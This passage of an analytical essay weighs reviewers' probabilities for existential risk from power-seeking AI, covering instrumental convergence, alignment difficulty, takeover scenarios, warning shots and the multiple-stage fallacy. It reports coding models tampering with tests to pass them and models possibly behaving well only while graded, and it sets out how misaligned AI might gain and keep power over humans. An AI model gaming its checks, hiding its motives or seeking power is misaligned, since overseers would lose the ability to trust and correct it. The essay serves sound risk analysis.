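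That conversation is weak evidence. GPT-4o evidently understands why the plan would be wrong, but a system can understand a value without acting on it. A system that wanted to disempower humanity would have given the same answer, since, as Thorstad himself remarks, it would hardly tell people what it wanted.

His criticism of the mathematics is stronger. The best-known theorem comes from the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, who modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The agent can enter a room with several states or shut down by entering a single state that it can never leave. For any assignment of rewards, at least as many of the ways to rearrange them among the states favour entering a room as favour shutting down, roughly because a room has more places where the highest reward could end up. In one of Thorstad's examples, shutdown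 is worth 3 to the agent, the best states in the left-hand room are worth 2 and the best in the right-hand room are worth 1, so the agent shuts down. If the 3 changes places with one of the 1s, the agent enters the right-hand room.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if someone swapped them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to turn him into a criminal by swapping the numbers, but does not make him more likely to be one. Garfinkel makes the same point with his toy car example.

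Thorstad also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to prefer it to either room, which would give developers an easy way to make AI safe. The obvious objection is that no intelligent agent would care how many ways there are to count sheep, but this implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do.

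Tarsney (2025), another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gives the best reply on behalf of instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probability distributions over outcomes, and compares four ways of making this precise. On three of them, Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants a better chance of the few good ones, and these are different kinds of power.

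The limit matters less as an agent gets closer to absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and rather little in a world where many agents compete and seeking power is risky. Carlsmith, who has since called this topic one of the weakest parts of his report, now holds a similar view. He notes that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though most won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. He doesn't see a very clean argument that a system will try to take over if doing so would be hard, but he lists worries that grow as takeover becomes easier.

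This answers part of Thorstad's demand, but an agent with firm enough scruples would leave even an easy opportunity alone, as Thorstad would leave the bank alone. Tarsney assumes complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but developers who train a system know something about them. He does not argue that aligning AI agents will be hard, and says it is unclear whether it will be.

Thorstad's arguments do not justify 0.1% either. Tarsney describes Thorstad's 2024 paper as mainly negative, and its successor is too, showing that the leading arguments fail to establish the dangerous claim. An estimate as low as 0.1% would require strong positive evidence that training will work, and for that Thorstad relies largely on the sensible behaviour of current language models. Replacing his 0.1% with Carlsmith's 40% would still raise Thorstad's total to only about 0.009%, because he also thought permanent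 disempowerment extremely unlikely.

### The evidence since 2021

Different evidence would count against Wallace, Garfinkel and Thorstad. Wallace expected developers to gain understanding of their systems as they made them more capable, so his view is weakened if they can build very capable systems without understanding them. Garfinkel's view requires that training works, but not that anyone knows why. Evidence that systems hide bad motives behind good behaviour would weaken it more. Thorstad could accept that some systems do this and still question whether their motives are bad enough for them to disempower humanity.

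So far the evidence has gone mostly against Wallace. Developers shape their models' goals largely by training them on examples of good answers and rewarding good results. He expected a less crude method, but this one works well enough for companies to sell the resulting models.

It also teaches models things their developers did not intend. Coding models rewarded for passing tests have sometimes tampered with the tests instead of fixing the program. This is the problem Carlsmith described, in a much milder form than a desire to take over the world. The reward was a stand-in for what people wanted, and the models pursued the reward instead. A model with this motive might behave well only while it believes it is being graded.

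Researchers have made some progress in interpreting models and can identify patterns of activity in a large language model that correspond to particular concepts. This is encouraging for Wallace, but Thorstad notes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret. Identifying a concept is also far from knowing whether a model like Carlsmith's science AI behaves well because it is honest or because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. And understanding is lagging behind capability, while Wallace's first point depends on the two advancing more or less together.

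Developers may not need to understand everything, however. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems built with current methods will have alien motives, and that this will be fatal. Carlsmith answers in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that safety depends on whether a system is motivated to reject opportunities to go rogue, which is a less demanding condition than having human-like values. Garfinkel's door-user would meet it, despite its strange behavior with fire exits. If Carlsmith is right, Wallace's 30% could turn out to be reasonable, but because training works well enough rather than because people came to understand AI motivation first.

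### Why Wallace's two low answers go together

Wallace could reply that we can't draw conclusions about APS systems from today's models. If building an APS system takes ideas that nobody has had yet, those ideas may include an understanding of motivation, and present training methods will turn out not to lead to one. This position is coherent and fits his 10% on timelines. But his two low answers then probably depend on the same belief, so evidence against one is also evidence against the other.

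His 30% applies to worlds where APS systems are feasible by 2070, however people manage to build them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone with his views would put alignment difficulty at 20% if the systems come from new understanding, and at 70%, Nanda's figure, if they come from more of today's training. To arrive at 30% overall, this person must give the first route a probability of 80% and the second 20%:

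80% × 20% + 20% × 70% = 30%

If the systems then arrive by the second route, the 20% no longer applies and alignment difficulty goes up to 70%. With timelines at 90% and Wallace's answers for the other premises, the risk becomes

90% × 80% × 70% × 95% × 75% ≈ 36%

instead of 15%. The 70% is open to dispute, and someone who agreed with Garfinkel would use 15% and get a risk of about 8%. Wallace's own two points cannot settle which of these figures is better, because both assume that APS systems will not come from training of the present kind.

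## What follows if misaligned systems are deployed

Wallace is no longer among the sceptics about what would happen once dangerous systems are tempting to deploy. Assuming the first three premises hold, he gave high-impact failures 95% and disempowerment 75%, which together put the chance that roughly all of humanity permanently loses power at 71%. The table below gives the same product for everyone who put a definite figure on each of the two premises. It leaves out Soares, who merged them, and Anonymous 2, who gave only bounds. It also shows what Wallace's total would have been with each person's two answers in place of his own.

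| | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Both | Wallace's total with these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 2.1% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 1.7% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 1.7% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 0.6% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
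| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.004% |

Wallace is as pessimistic as Lifland, whose total is 30%, about what follows if misaligned systems are deployed, and almost three times as pessimistic as Carlsmith. None of the other reviewers in the table with totals of 2% or less goes above 15%. Carlsmith's summary of Wallace's review gives no reason for either answer, since its three points all concern timelines and alignment.

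The products of the reviewers' probabilities are easier to compare than their separate answers. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he would rather have skipped the trillion-dollar premise, because he did not know what to picture. The damage might be a financial crash, a laboratory leak or costly political unrest, and some of these would be much more worrying signs of a coming takeover than others. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for example by running a successful economy of their own and reaching space first.

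### Whether people could regain control

Aschenbrenner made the most detailed case for expecting people to recover. He accepted a 65% probability of high-impact failures, since a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI, but he gave disempowerment a probability of only 20%. He saw society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. His main example was China, which he considered very misaligned. It has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, but it has not taken over the world.

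A misaligned APS system would also face rivals, including many AIs built for narrower jobs such as cyber-defence. Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to tell one system to fight another. If a system began to do serious harm, the US Navy could stop shipments of chips and missiles could destroy its data centres. He took long-term deception more seriously, but for that to succeed, many different systems, including those that rival militaries had built to fight each other, would have to fail in the same way and appear harmless for years.

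Carlsmith replied that humans could lose power even if no single AI won. Chimpanzees have very little power compared with humans, even though humans constantly compete and no one human has taken over the world. He imagined a world of evenly matched AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They hold one another in check, but no person or human institution can compete with any of them. To be safe in such a world, people would need aligned APS systems of their own or some other lasting advantage, such as better cybersecurity or control of the chips. He regarded advantages other than aligned systems as a temporary fix if the AIs kept improving.

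He also doubted the specific remedies. Anyone who can make a misaligned system fight reliably on their side has come close to solving the alignment problem, and they would be tempted to give the system more resources to help it win. Training uses most of the computing power, so a finished system may not need a large share of the world's chips to be dangerous. It could also buy or steal access to chips, or work under the protection of a company or government.

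The chimpanzee comparison shows that competition alone is not enough. It is less useful as a forecast, because chimpanzees never controlled humans' electricity supply or chose which humans to create. People would start with nearly all the power, and Carlsmith expected a period of complicated bargaining between humans and moderately powerful AIs, which he found somewhat comforting. Levinstein, who put disempowerment at 50%, wanted more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned AIs and to humans' advantages other than intelligence. But he also raised the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily.

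How quickly misaligned systems gain power also matters. Garfinkel could not tell whether to imagine a single disaster or a slow process in which AIs took a little more control each year. Carlsmith was more hopeful about the slow process, because people might notice and coordinate. He put most weight on two other scenarios, one in which a few systems gain a decisive advantage and one in which misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways within about five years.

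### Warning shots

Anonymous 1 gave high-impact failures only a 10% probability, expecting people to learn from small failures before a large one happened. The reviewer also thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. The same reviewer's 90% for disempowerment is consistent with the 10% estimate, because if people usually learn from small failures, a trillion-dollar failure is a sign that this learning has gone badly wrong.

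Soares disagreed. He thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He argued that a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds could finish in the same time, and that AI might pass from one level to the other in a weekend. Carlsmith answered that technologies usually improve gradually. The first powered aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years before any could cross the Atlantic. But he had some sympathy for Soares's argument and was considering raising his estimate for disempowerment because of it.

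Soares's second reason was that institutions would fail to act on any warning they got. He expected the last years before powerful AI to resemble *Catch-22* more than *Saving Private Ryan*, with everyone fumbling. Although the coronavirus had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, he predicted that governments would still not stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a handful of academics defend that research, while enormous business interests support AI.

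Aschenbrenner had drawn the opposite lesson from the same pandemic, concluding that society is far too cautious about new technology and would take extraordinary steps to shut down a dangerous AI. He pointed out that regulators suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and that no country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines sooner, though doing so could have given it a large advantage.

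Both men may be right about the pandemic. Governments can be strict about products that people are about to use and careless about research whose dangers are remote. An AI that had just caused a trillion dollars of damage would seem more like the vaccine, except that millions of people might already depend on it. Carlsmith found Soares's example fairly compelling, but noted how strongly people reacted to the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He could imagine research bans and threats to bomb other countries' computing clusters if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it.

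Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways suitable ones could fail to occur. Nanda wanted Carlsmith to make warning shots a separate premise, and thought he had described the people deciding on deployment as too rational. These arguments would support answers as high as Wallace's, though his reasons may have been quite different.

### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

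Some reviewers thought that humanity's loss of power might not be so bad. Tarsney, who gave the catastrophe premise 80%, found it plausible that in some of these scenarios people should have given the AI systems power but hadn't. Garfinkel, who gave it 75%, suggested that people who kept control might enslave AI systems that deserve better, allow far fewer of them than would be morally ideal, or create many that suffer. If humans would never give up control willingly, Garfinkel argued, losing it by accident could be better than keeping it.

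Aschenbrenner went furthest, at 50%. He expected people to stop any AI with terrible goals, so one that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. It might maximise GDP and neglect opera, an outcome he thought could be better than what society does now. He compared the most likely outcome to a win for a political party one dislikes. He also suggested that an AI might develop better values than ours, because evolution, also a crude process, produced human morality. Carlsmith disagreed with both points. He thought most people in these scenarios would want to stop the takeover but be unable to, and that a system trained to maximise clicks would keep pursuing clicks no matter how intelligent it became.

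Aschenbrenner's first reason does little to justify his 50%, because he had already excluded most of the mild takeovers from his 20% for disempowerment. His second reason is mainly a disagreement about ethics. Wallace did not respond to this premise, and using Aschenbrenner's 50% for it would halve Wallace's total to 0.9%.

Thorstad gave the premise 98%. His doubt was about whether the loss of power would be permanent, and his 0.5% for disempowerment means that people would regain control after 199 out of 200 trillion-dollar failures. Even the superforecasters, at 5%, were ten times as worried. This answer and his 0.1% for alignment difficulty account for nearly all of the gap between his total and everyone else's. His original calculation is

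75% × 20% × 0.1% × 30% × 0.5% × 98% ≈ 0.00002%

and with Wallace's answers to those two premises it becomes

75% × 20% × 30% × 30% × 75% × 98% ≈ 1%.

The first replacement multiplies Thorstad's total by 300 and the second by 150, so together they raise it 45,000-fold. Either one alone would leave it below 0.01%. With Thorstad's two answers, Wallace's total would fall to 0.00004%. Both men's actual totals are low, but Wallace doesn't share either of the beliefs that make Thorstad's so small.

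### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Several people objected to Carlsmith's method as well as his numbers. The standard example of the multiple-stage fallacy is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican nominee and estimated his chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

Soares argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each premise something like 50%. Six premises then multiply to 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three to 1 in 8, or 12.5%, whatever the topic. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures. Soares also thought that the probabilities should rise sharply towards the end, because if the first few unlikely things have happened, some common cause probably makes the rest likely too. Even he found this hard to allow for, since his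 rough answers to three premises multiply to 77%, but his equally rough guesses at all six multiply to 69%.

The multiplication is correct. The objection is that people choose the numbers badly and that the product leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false.

Soares and Lifland added that the structure of Carlsmith's argument makes survival seem more likely. Humanity survives if any one of the six premises fails, so it seems to have six chances. Soares suggested listing what survival requires instead. Someone who thought that three things all had to go right, and gave them probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, would get a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that such a list depends on all three being necessary. For example, an unimpressive research community might still solve the alignment problem if it turned out to be easy.

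Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for a position from which they can expect to win. The equivalent for AI would be a state in which nobody, including people who learn to build APS systems later, will deploy one that disempowers humanity. He thought readers who estimate the chance of a catastrophe tend to imagine one system or group of systems and forget how many actors have to be stopped. Carlsmith agreed that such a state is necessary, but thought a forecast of good futures in general would cover too many other things, such as human misuse of AI.

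The defence of splitting a claim into stages is that leaving it whole can mislead just as easily. In 2021 a commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy explained much of their disagreement. Carlsmith replied in the same discussion that a claim left whole can hide how many things it requires. He later gave Soares the example of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, which does require several unlikely events. He thought that if a common cause links the stages, the argument should include that cause as a premise. For Trump, that premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner.

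Carlsmith's own numbers show little sign of the bias in this part of the argument. In the shorter version that Soares answered, a single premise covers everything from deployment to catastrophe, and Carlsmith gave it 20%. His probabilities for the last three premises of the longer version multiply to 25%, so splitting the single premise did not lower his estimate, though he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

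The bias seems to have affected other people's estimates too. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his total, partly because of this bias and partly because he thought the most pessimistic experts deserved some deference. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Reviews*, Garfinkel wrote that his own 0.4% had surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He accepted that the number of premises might have lowered his estimate.

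Good Judgment added a question about this, asking the superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed significantly from their direct estimate, and in which direction (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*). The group's overall figure is about five times the product of its medians. The bias would produce such a gap, but there are other possible explanations.

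The argument resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky cited Carlsmith's 5% in an online discussion as an example of the fallacy. He said Carlsmith's estimate allowed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another participant pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, which is a narrower claim, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. But the participant agreed that the report suffered from the fallacy, since AIs could take over without such incentives. He or she would have given the premise 90% or 95%. Using 95% would raise Wallace's total only from 1.7% to 2.0%.

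### How far the objection could move Wallace's 2%

Wallace seems to have been willing to give extreme answers. He used both 10% and 95%, and his four answers after timelines multiply to 17%, well above the 6% that four answers of 50% would give. Raising his last two answers would also change his total little. Setting both to 100% would bring it to 2.4%, and setting incentives to 100% as well would bring it to 3%.

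The objection is stronger against his 30% for alignment difficulty. He thought APS systems unlikely by 2070, so their arrival by then would surprise him, and Soares advises reconsidering the later premises after a surprise. If Wallace had raised his estimate to Nanda's 70%, his total would be 4%. A fivefold correction, like the one Garfinkel's surprise suggests, would require about 85% for alignment difficulty even if every other later premise were at 100%.

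Wallace gives the timelines premise a probability of 10%, so his total cannot exceed 10% unless he comes to expect APS systems sooner, even if his estimates for the later premises are corrected. The timelines premise comes first, so he cannot have set it too low by forgetting to assume the others. Routes to catastrophe outside the six premises would add little, because nearly all of them still require an APS system to be built.
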